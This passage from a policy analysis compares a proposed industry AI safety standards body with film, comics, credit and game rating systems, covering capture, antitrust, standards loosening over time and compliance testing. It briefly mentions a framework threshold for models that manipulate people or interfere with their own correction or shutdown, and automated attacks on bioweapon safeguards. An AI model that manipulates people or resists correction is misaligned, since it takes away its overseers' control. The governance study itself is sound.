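In January 2007 the association announced changes. It published its rules, named the senior raters and promised formal training. It tightened the requirement that raters leave once their children had grown up, and it opened the appeals board to some members from outside the studios and cinema chains. Filmmakers appealing a rating could also compare their film with earlier ones. Independents had particularly wanted this, because their most natural argument is "you gave a studio film an R for the same thing." The current rules still allow these comparisons, with a warning to board members that they may be misleading.

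These changes answered the complaints about secrecy better than the complaints about control, since the association's head still appoints the chair. The association argues that the raters are ordinary parents, that members stay out of individual ratings and that hardly anyone appeals. It can also point to parents' satisfaction, but CARA's 2025 survey of parents can't detect favouritism. CARA asked whether the ratings were accurate in general, and parents could be quite happy with a system that gave studios the benefit of the doubt on borderline films. Producers may rarely appeal because they think the ratings are fair, or because they think an appeal is hopeless.

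The 2011 study can't show whether the changes helped. The researchers announced their result in March 2010, so most of the films they studied probably came out under the old procedures.

### Rivals who were shut out

Favouritism can also mean treating outsiders harshly. Many comics historians see the Comics Code as an example, because its ban on horror titles hit EC especially hard. EC, William Gaines's company, sold *The Vault of Horror* and several similar comics. John Goldwater, president of the new association behind the Code, ran Archie Comics, which sold wholesome stories about teenagers and lost nothing under the ban.

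EC's last fight with the reviewers suggests they could be arbitrary as well as strict. In 1955 the Code's administrator objected to "Judgment Day", a science fiction story in which the final panel shows that an astronaut is black, though nothing in the Code forbade this. Gaines threatened to make the objection public and printed the story unchanged, but it appeared in the last comic book EC published.

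It is hard to prove that competitors set out to destroy EC. Gaines had defended a cover showing a severed head in televised testimony to the Senate subcommittee, so any code meant to calm the public would have hurt EC. Such a code served the competitors' commercial interest and also answered the public's anger, an overlap that often makes an industry's safety rules hard to judge.

Independent film companies took their complaints to court, with little success. In 1990 Miramax sued over the X rating for Pedro Almodóvar's *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!* The New York judge, Charles Ramos, severely criticised the system, partly because it used no experts and put economic pressure on serious films. But he ruled for the association because Miramax had not shown that the rating lacked a rational basis. The association introduced the NC-17 rating about two months later, and the lawsuit may have contributed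 to that change.

Maljack Productions, another outsider, sued over the X rating for *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer*. It alleged that the association had broken antitrust law and was biased against nonmembers. Maljack never won a ruling that the ratings were an illegal restraint of trade, but in 1995 a federal appeals court let it pursue a claim that the association had failed to rate the film in good faith.

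A similar case would probably not reach a public courtroom today. Under the 2020 rules, anyone who submits a film agrees to settle disputes over its rating by mediation and then binding arbitration in Los Angeles. This saves both sides money, but it may also keep evidence of bias from ever becoming public. An AI body could easily put the same clause in its membership contract.

### An AI body that depends on its members' money

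Aidan Gomez of Cohere made his "cartel" charge in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei called for slower development. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he objects that a few dominant companies would write the rules and decide how fast the technology advances. He compares the plan to a 1985 European antitrust waiver, which car makers won by arguing that modern cars were too complex and too dangerous for just anyone to sell and service. The history he cites is relevant even though he has an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes with the three companies and could lose business if customers started asking for SAFA certificates.

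His main example is credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies an official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, because mergers had absorbed the few others that gained the status in between. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies to rate those bonds. Before 2008 the agencies gave their highest grade to many securities built from risky mortgages, which then collapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations essay, which is more sympathetic to the idea of a standards body, also calls credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluation.

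The analogy fits some versions of the AI plan better than others. A bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another, and the agencies knew it. SAFA would be a single body, so a developer, like a studio dealing with CARA, would have no alternative. But SAFA also plans to accredit independent auditors, and under the White House accord each company hires its own. Suppose there are three auditors, each with a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If SAFA assigns one, the model has a 20% chance of getting through. If the developer can consult all three and hire the most favourable, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, though the real figure would be lower because auditors tend to make the same mistakes. SAFA could remove most of this problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

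Funding from a small number of members is a separate danger. If the three founders paid equal shares, losing one would cut the body's budget by a third. A founder would not have to threaten to leave, since the head of the body could work out the loss. CARA has never depended that heavily on one customer.

The main argument for industry funding is Hassabis's point that expert staff and computing power are expensive. He is probably right about the cost, but companies can pay for a body without controlling it. The Council on Foreign Relations essay recommends that industry pay for shared testing equipment, while people with no industry funding write the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit money and access to their models, including unreleased ones,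 for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

This looks workable, partly because writing standards costs far less than running tests. A foundation or government might be able to pay for the standards even if it couldn't afford the tests. CARA's experience also suggests that the power to appoint people matters at least as much as the fees, so the founders would have to give up the right to choose the body's head, which they don't appear to have done. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the three companies approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming SAFA's chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026, and before that was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

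### Board members and testers with divided loyalties

A board majority of public members would help, but it may not last. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations essay describes a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. On a board with seven public members and six from industry, a single public member who started consulting for an AI company could give industry an effective majority without changing the official count.

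The people reportedly under discussion for SAFA show how hard it would be to find experts without such ties. The list 李 gives for scientific advisers includes Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing center. He and Beth Barnes, who is also on the list, both used to work at OpenAI. These ties don't suggest dishonesty, and both have spent years warning about the dangers of advanced AI. But a rule like CARA's, which bars anyone with another connection to the industry, would exclude them and most of the other people who can do the job.

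Testers would have a subtler conflict of interest. A young researcher at a standards body may hope for a much better-paid job at a company whose models the body judges, and one who came from such a company may still own its shares. The Council on Foreign Relations essay recommends stable careers, scholarships in return for years of service, and conflict rules, so that evaluation stops being a step toward a job at a lab. The easiest conflict rule to enforce would be making testers sell their shares. Banning them from joining a developer for two years after they leave would be harder, because it would put off some of the best applicants.

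If favouritism did develop, people outside the body would have trouble proving it. Waguespack and Sorenson studied 2,404 films. To have a good chance of detecting a gap between members and non-members as large as 60% versus 30%, a researcher would need about 42 borderline models from each group and an independent score of how dangerous each model was. Frontier companies release too few models for this, and most are not borderline, so the public would have to judge the body mainly by its rules and appointments.

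### Antitrust law and agreed delays

Members could also favour themselves by agreeing to compete less. An agreement between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their models may protect the public, but it is also the kind of agreement among competitors that US antitrust law exists to prevent. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

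FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Within days of Amodei's essay, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing in public to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would get less for their money, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several chief executives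 saying that a slowdown would be a good idea is not quite an agreement. A company that independently decides to delay its own model takes no antitrust risk.

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks a bare agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to survive in court, because companies that maximise profits can't be trusted to choose the right pace for everyone else. Courts treat genuine standard-setting much more leniently, under the "rule of reason", which requires a challenger to show that the standard-setting group has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. Hovenkamp says that members of such a group may agree not to deploy a product that the group has identified as unsafe.

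Courts punish standards bodies that let competitors rig the result. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering society itself liable after volunteers with ties to a competitor used its name to cast doubt on the safety of a rival's device. SAFA would therefore have a legal as well as a moral reason to keep its members' employees away from decisions about Meta or Cohere.

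On this reading, a rule that no member may release a model until it passes a published hacking test has a reasonable chance in court. The general slowdown that Hassabis wants the body to be able to coordinate has a much worse chance. The companies' main argument for a slowdown is that competition pushes everyone to release models too early. Engineers made a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), defending their ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected it because it would not accept that competition itself was the danger.

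Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One cited the engineers' case. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and does not name them, so their opinions can't be treated as representative of the profession. Such a letter also would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the users in Florida and California, from suing.

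The companies may need less permission than they are asking for. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves them considerable room for joint safety work. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July with a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. The exemption would not cover an agreement to delay a release. Official encouragement does not provide much protection either. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, but the Supreme Court decided in 1940 that informal approval from officials does not make a price-fixing agreement legal.

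Even without supervision by a public agency, the companies could reduce the legal risk by having the body publish its test results and letting each developer decide on its own whether to release its model. But then no agreement would prohibit a developer from releasing a model that failed the tests.

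## How standards loosen over time

If a rating body favours some firms, the others will complain, but nobody in the industry has a reason to complain if it becomes slightly more lenient toward everyone each year. Critics of the American film ratings call this ratings creep, meaning that the same rating gradually allows stronger content. Researchers have found good evidence of it for violence and mixed evidence for sex and swearing. AI companies have had written safety rules for their own models only since 2023, but they have already revised them many times, sometimes removing promises that would have been expensive to keep.

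### What the film studies found

In the best-known study, Kimberly Thompson of Harvard's School of Public Health and Fumie Yokota (2004) compared the ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with content information from the websites Kids-in-Mind and Screen It. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'*, violence increased in films rated PG and PG-13, sex in those rated PG, PG-13 and R, and profanity in those rated PG-13 and R. The researchers concluded that the PG-13 films of 2003 might have received an R in 1992, as Esensten reports in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*.

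The average score of PG-13 films can rise even if the raters' standard stays the same. If PG-13 covers 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale of violence, ten PG-13 films spread evenly over that range average 50. If studios then take ten films that would have scored 65 and trim each to 59, the average for all twenty is 54.5, which is 9% higher. The Harvard result therefore fits a looser standard but doesn't prove one. The websites' reviewers may also have changed their own scoring over the period, in either direction.

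*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* (Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer, 2010) measured changes in rating standards more directly, by scoring the explicitness of 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. Both sex and violence became more explicit after the ratings began in 1968. The researchers found ratings creep only for violence, with films that would once have received an R increasingly getting a PG-13. Explicit sex increased only in R-rated films.

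A smaller study compared the 15 top-grossing PG-13 films from each of 1988, 1997 and 2006. It found more violence in both later years than in 1988 but no similar increase in other adult content, a result that Pacific Standard's *A Brief History of Increasingly Violent PG-13 Films* also describes. Only the Harvard study, then, found that standards for sex had loosened too. It covered many more films, including ones that few people saw, so perhaps the raters relaxed about sex mainly in smaller films. The websites may also have scored sex differently from the academic coders.

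To measure gun violence in popular films, Bushman and colleagues (2013) randomly selected half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012, 945 in all, and divided each into five-minute segments. For the films since 1985, coders noted the segments in which a character fired a handheld gun to hurt or kill someone. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013), gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985 and in 2012 exceeded that in R-rated films. A typical PG-13 film went from one such segment to more than three.

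The exact multiple is uncertain. PG-13 films made up less than a third of the top 30 in the mid-1980s, so the starting figure for a single year would rest on about five films or fewer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center itself later described the same increase as "more than doubled". The direction of the change is much more certain, since an update to 2015 found that popular PG-13 films still had more gun violence than popular R-rated ones. MPR News' *Study* (2013) noted another limit, that a sample of hits reflects what audiences like as much as what Hollywood makes.

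The most recent large study searched the subtitles of more than 160,000 films from 1970 to 2020 for verbs such as "kill" and "murder", and found that characters talk about killing more than they used to (Ohio State University's *A rising trend of ‘murderous verbs’ in movies over 50 years* (2025)). The study doesn't test the ratings, but film dialogue in general has become more violent, so at least part of the change in PG-13 films probably started outside the rating board.

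### The replies

Jack Valenti, who created the ratings, called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" because it assumed society had not changed. "Has the society changed in the last 15 years?" he asked Esensten. A spokeswoman for his association gave the same defence nine years later in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find*, saying that standards change and "the rating system is built to change with them."

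This is a good reply in principle, since CARA's ratings are supposed to follow parents' opinions, but the ratings have probably moved in the same direction as parents and gone further. Surveys suggest that parents have become more accepting of screen violence. However, when Romer, Jamieson and colleagues showed parents bloodless shootings in *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (2018), even relatively unrestrictive parents thought them suitable only from about 15 or 16. In CARA's own 2025 survey, parents were also stricter about swearing than its guide. The comparison is partly circular, because parents form their idea of a normal PG-13 film partly by watching films that CARA has rated PG-13.

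In *"Ratings Creep"*, in the *National Catholic Register*, the film critic Steven Greydanus questioned whether standards had loosened generally, and listed older films with surprisingly mild ratings. *Adventures in Babysitting* (1987) used the F-word in two consecutive lines and still got a PG-13. *Big* and *Eight Men Out* used it and got a PG, although PG-13 already existed. *The Goonies* (1985) had a drug reference and a PG. Greydanus also objected to the Harvard researchers' examples. They had said that *The Santa Clause 2*, rated G, was more violent than the PG-rated original, but in the original Santa slips off a roof and apparently dies, which might upset a small child more than slapstick does.

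Greydanus accepted that ratings creep was probably real overall, and his examples suggest where it happens. Swearing and drug references are easy for a rater to count, and CARA has mostly kept its limits on them or made them stricter. Rating violence takes judgement, because CARA's definition of PG-13 excluded violence that was "both realistic and extreme or persistent", and raters could interpret each of those words a little more loosely without breaking the rule.

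### Why the line moves

Studios have a commercial reason to want a PG-13, because anyone can buy a ticket and teenagers buy a lot of them. PG-13 films grew from less than a third of the 30 top-grossing films in 1985–87 to more than half in 2013–15, while R-rated films fell from 40% to 23%. Thompson and Yokota found that PG-13 and R-rated films whose only stated reason for the rating was violence took in more money than the others. Studios therefore had the most to gain by fitting more violence into a PG-13, which is also where the evidence of creep is strongest. This explains why studios push for looser standards, but not why CARA would agree to them, since it collects its fee whatever rating it gives.

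Producers get much of what they want by removing only what the raters object to. According to Daniel Romer, the psychologist behind several of these studies, violent films often get a PG-13 by leaving out blood and suffering (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2018). A rule against gore is unlikely to limit the number of shootings. *G.I. Joe: Retaliation*, a PG-13 film from 2013, had gun violence in nine of its 22 five-minute segments.

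Raters can loosen the standard themselves by comparing each new film with recent ones. A film slightly stronger than last year's strongest PG-13 seems close enough, gets the same rating, and becomes the comparison for next year. Suppose the standard allows 2% more violence each year. A change that small would be hard to notice, but after 20 years the standard would allow about 49% more violence than it originally did (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). If raters instead compared every film with the original standard and were 2% too lenient each time, they would still allow only 2% more violence after 20 years.

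Raters' small errors are less likely to cancel out when producers choose which precedents to mention, even if raters are too strict as often as they are too lenient. A producer who wants a milder rating will cite the most lenient recent decision and has no reason to cite the strictest. Since 2007 producers have been able to cite past decisions in appeals, which was fairer to independents but may have helped loosen the standard.

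Raters may also get used to what they see. In 2014 Romer and colleagues showed 1,000 parents six short film scenes, some violent and some sexual, in random order. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (2014) gives the youngest age at which parents would let someone see each film:

| Content | After the first scene | After the sixth scene |
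|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Sex | 17.2 | 14.0 |

The order was random, so milder scenes at the end can't explain the fall. The fall was larger among parents who had watched at least 11 films in the previous week, whose answers dropped from 16.6 to 12. CARA's raters watch two or three films a day, and Romer suggested that a rater might change an R to a PG-13 just from seeing the film a second time.

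However, the experiment lasted about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether the effect persists the next day. The 2018 study also complicates the explanation. In it, 610 parents watched four scenes of gun violence with the blood edited out. Half saw characters with a good reason to shoot, and half saw characters without one. The parents became more upset with each scene rather than numb, but those who watched the justified shootings still became more willing to let children see them. Romer and colleagues concluded that the violence had come to seem normal.

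Raters' dulled reactions probably can't cause decades of loosening standards by themselves. Ordinary raters serve for at most seven years, and each replacement starts with an ordinary parent's reactions. If new raters judged only by their own reactions, the board would stay somewhat more lenient than the public but would not become steadily more lenient. A lasting trend requires something that continues beyond individual raters' terms, such as a collection of lenient precedents or a general change among parents. An AI body that rotated its testers would therefore still need to check whether its precedents were becoming more lenient.

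### Three years of revisions at Anthropic

The closest AI equivalent to a rating standard is the safety framework, a document in which a developer says which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then use. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

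The first full revision came in October 2024, after Anthropic had finished one set of tests three days past its three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says that the longer interval avoids rushed and lower-quality testing. That is quite plausible, but a company that only wanted a looser deadline could give the same reason. The revision also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds.

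The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records seven further versions up to July 2026. These are the changes that most affect how strict the policy is:

| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Tighter | Clarified when stronger safeguards were needed |
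| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring security against sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by users was the larger danger |
| February 2026 | Ended the unconditional promise to pause | Looser | One company cannot control the total risk |
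| February 2026 | Required regular public reports on risk | Tighter | More openness and accountability |
| April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | None stated |
| July 2026 | Required full, unredacted risk reports to go to at least 200 employees, where all staff with regular clearance had been entitled to them | Looser | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share widely |

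The February 2026 rewrite matters most. Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had partly worked, since it led the company to build better safeguards against biological weapons and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds proved ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, and couldn't show that it was high either. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report saying that the highest level of security for a model was "currently not possible".

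The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor).

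Critics thought a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep was not worth much. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The company had said from the start that it would revise the policy, but removing the duty to stop is a much bigger revision than changing how to test a model.

What remains of that duty depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic promises to delay if necessary to match their safeguards. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This last case looks the most likely,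 since the leading models were a few points apart in October.

The written policy is an imperfect guide to the company's behaviour. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could catch up. Amodei presented Anthropic's steps as voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them over time. It is hard to call the company simply lax when it weakened a promise in February but held back its own products in November. Still, customers and rivals can't plan around voluntary restraint as they could around a rule, because the company can end it at will.

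### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and clauses about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most direct link between one company's safeguards and another's conduct. Under it, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of a change that made testing for political disinformation voluntary.

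OpenAI's rules became more demanding in practice in 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. The company announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and that this required stronger safeguards.

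OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence that companies don't always redefine a threshold when a valuable model reaches it. OpenAI accepted the inconvenient classification and added protections. But it was also rewriting the framework that contains the threshold, and as of early December it does not appear to have published the new version. If that version raises the Critical level for hacking, the evidence will be weaker.

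Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. In the February version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It gave much the same reason as Anthropic, that safeguards at one company do little for society if others don't have them. The September version mostly tightened the framework. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and gave more attention to models that might interfere with attempts to correct them or shut them down.

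All these clauses rest on a sensible argument. If criminals can already get a certain kind of help from a rival's unprotected model, refusing them the same help may inconvenience honest users without preventing many attacks. But when several companies use this argument at once, standards fall because each company compares its safeguards with the wrong thing, as happens with film precedents. Suppose that on an invented scale three developers have safeguards of 100, 80 and 60, and a newcomer releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards of 10. If each of the three may relax as long as it stays above the weakest rival, they can all drop to 11, and the least careful company has set the standard for everyone.

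OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a fall that large, if OpenAI applies it strictly. But OpenAI may often have occasion to use the clause, because open-weight models such as Z.ai's have weak safeguards and are only months behind the leaders. Anthropic has tried to make marginal arguments harder to use. If such an argument is a major part of a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and the report must state any significant risk in absolute terms.

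Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, the companies they turned down become more interested in it. A joint body such as SAFA could strengthen this effect by applying the same rules to every member. Anthropic suggests in its policy that independent standards bodies and auditors might enforce high standards until governments do. Members of a joint body could no longer use another member's weaker standards as an excuse, but they could still point to companies outside it.

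### Learning and erosion

A framework for a technology this new would be worse if it never changed. Some of Anthropic's early tests were placeholders that would have measured the wrong things if kept. A revision looks more like learning when the company makes it because of new information about the danger, and more like erosion when the company makes it because the rule has proved burdensome. By this criterion, the new thresholds of March 2025 were learning. Dropping the unconditional promise to pause was closer to erosion, because Anthropic's main reason concerned competitors rather than the harmlessness of its models, although ambiguous test results also played a part.

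The May 2025 change on insiders is harder to classify. Anthropic said it expected weapons misuse to come mostly from users who got around a model's safeguards, not from an employee who stole the model. That makes sense, but the company first put its stricter security standard into effect that same month, when a company would most like to have fewer people to defend against. An outsider can't tell which consideration mattered more. It would help if developers said in advance what evidence would lead them to relax a rule, and did not apply the relaxed rule to models already under review.

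The film evidence suggests that the move from fixed tests to judgement needs particularly close watching. Anthropic now relies on whether a developer can make a "strong argument" for safety, and admits that people may have very different ideas of a good assessment. It had good reason to change, because a fixed test can become useless within a year. But CARA's standard loosened most on violence, where its rules left the most to judgement. Developers can reduce this problem by setting goals that outsiders can check. In February 2026, Anthropic said it would build an automated system that could defeat its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who are paid for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the two and met the goal in October, almost three months early.

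An AI body can't use Valenti's defence, because a model's abilities don't depend on public opinion. Suppose a model can break into 30 out of 100 hospital networks. In five years the public may find this unremarkable, but the model will still be able to break into those networks unless their security has improved. Familiarity could even make matters worse if reviewers stop being alarmed after watching many models break into test networks.

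Better defences, however, are a good reason to loosen a limit. If the hospitals repair their software and a model that was once held back can then break into only three of them, the body could reasonably release it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage if they use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. The body would have to measure the repairs rather than assume them, since many hospitals are slow to update their software.

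A release body could check whether its standard has loosened by keeping a few old models and putting them through its current review every year. Even if the tests changed every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, the old models would stay the same. If a model that the body refused in 2027 would pass in 2029, the body should be able to name the defences that had improved in between. If it can't, its standard has probably loosened.

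## Checking whether the rules are followed

A rating body can keep its standard unchanged and still achieve little if shops ignore the ratings. The evidence on compliance is unusually good for entertainment because a government agency tested American shops and cinemas between 2000 and 2012 by trying to buy from them. AI companies have made many written safety promises since 2023, but outsiders have checked these promises mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

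### The undercover shoppers

The FTC sent teenagers aged 13 to 16, without a parent, to buy products that the industries' own labels marked as unsuitable for them. Its 2003 survey covered 899 shops and cinemas in 39 states. The teenagers reported whether they could buy the product, whether the clerk asked their age and whether the shop displayed any rating information. The table shows how often they succeeded, by the year each survey began.

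| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs | Unrated DVDs of R-rated films | Labelled music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | – | – | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | – | – | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | – | 83% |
| 2005 | 42% | – | – | – | – |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | 47% | 50% | 56% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 58% | 72% |
| 2010 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 47% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 30% | 47% |

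A dash means there is no figure for that year. The FTC (2008) reported sales of DVDs and music only as "roughly half", so the three 2008 figures for them come from adding up its results for individual chains. The ESRB dates the last two surveys to 2011 and 2013, when the FTC published them.

In 2000, teenagers could buy a labelled album as easily as a Mature game. By 2012, games were the hardest of these products to buy and music was still the easiest. Progress was uneven, and sales of music and DVDs to teenagers rose between 2008 and 2009.

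In the FTC survey that began in November 2010, 13% of 278 attempts to buy games succeeded, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The fall from 20% was statistically significant, but results for single chains are much less certain. According to the FTC, Target became the first major retailer to refuse every shopper in a category in 2012. That result came from 37 attempts, and by the 3/n rule for tests that find no failures, Target's true failure rate could still have been as high as about 8%.

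### Why games did better than music

The same clerks often sold games, music and films. In 2008 Best Buy sold a Mature game to 20% of the teenagers who tried to buy one, a labelled album to 53%, an R-rated DVD to 62% and an unrated DVD to 81%. In a 2012 survey, Target sold an R-rated DVD to 51% of shoppers who tried and a Mature game to none. General carelessness can't explain such gaps within one company, so the chains must have treated games differently.

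One reason is that the ESRB worked directly with retailers. In the mid-2000s it formed a council of large chains, which agreed to explain the ratings to customers, train their staff and accept regular test purchases by the ESRB. A chain could therefore find out which branches were enforcing the ratings poorly without waiting for the FTC. The record companies had no rating body to run a programme like this. Clerks also have less to enforce with the music label, because it warns of explicit content without naming an age, whereas the ESRB's Mature rating means 17 and over.

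Large chains also had the staff to carry out a policy. In the FTC's 2005 survey, national retailers sold Mature games to 35% of the teenagers, while local and regional shops sold them to 63%. Clerks at the national retailers asked the shopper's age 55% of the time, compared with 35% at the smaller shops.

Fear of legislation helped too. EMA, the retailers' trade association, recalled in its *FTC Survey* that it was "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results. Retailers then revised their policies and repeated their staff training. In 2013, two years after winning *Brown*, EMA called good enforcement its best argument against government regulation.

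The FTC's practice of naming chains probably mattered less than it seems. Its releases on the 2003 and 2005 surveys gave no results by chain, yet sales of Mature games to minors had already halved by then. Named chains did improve afterwards. Target's rate of selling these games to minors fell from 29% in 2008 to 8% in 2010 and then to zero. But the FTC also named the chains that sold labelled music, and the overall rate for music rose the following year. One cinema chain, National Amusements, went from the best result in 2008 (13%) to the worst of the named chains in 2010 (45%), though each figure is based on 15 attempts or fewer. Naming a company seems to work best when it already has a programme and someone in charge of it who would be embarrassed by a bad result.

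Shops changed their behaviour largely without the threat of formal penalties, which is encouraging for voluntary systems. Selling a Mature game to a 15-year-old was generally legal, so the FTC could publish its findings but could not fine the shop. The ESRB can punish publishers, including with fines for undisclosed content, but it has no similar power over cashiers.

However, a shop that refuses a teenager loses only one sale, and it may not lose even that if the teenager comes back with a parent.

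### The label for loot boxes

Shop visits now cover only a small part of the market, because most games are sold as downloads. An online store can check the account and payment method, but not whether the person using a parent's account is 12 or 40. Researchers running a survey today would have to open child accounts, try to buy Mature games with them and test whether the parental controls stopped the purchase. The old surveys also tested only whether shops enforced the labels, not whether the labels were correct.

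Loot boxes, which are paid random rewards in games, gave an outside researcher a chance to test the labels. A player might pay a few dollars for a virtual chest without knowing whether it contains a rare weapon or something worthless. Critics say that this resembles gambling and that children can spend a lot of money on it. In April 2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI, announced a notice for games with this feature, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) adopted the same wording for Google's app store.

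*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) tested the notice in two ways, first by comparing the ESRB's labels with PEGI's. Both bodies define loot boxes in effectively the same way, so a game with the notice in Europe should also have it in North America. But 60.6% of the games that one body had labelled lacked the other's label. The figure was 16.1% by a method that Xiao considered fairer to the bodies. Most of the mismatches arose because the ESRB would not add the notice to older games, whereas PEGI had added it to many of them. Xiao also found five cases in which a body had missed the loot boxes, and the bodies admitted two of them.

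For the second test, he looked for the notice on 100 popular games on Google's store that were known to contain loot boxes, and found it on 29% of them. The threshold for success was 95%, according to Peer Community In, which organised the review of the study.

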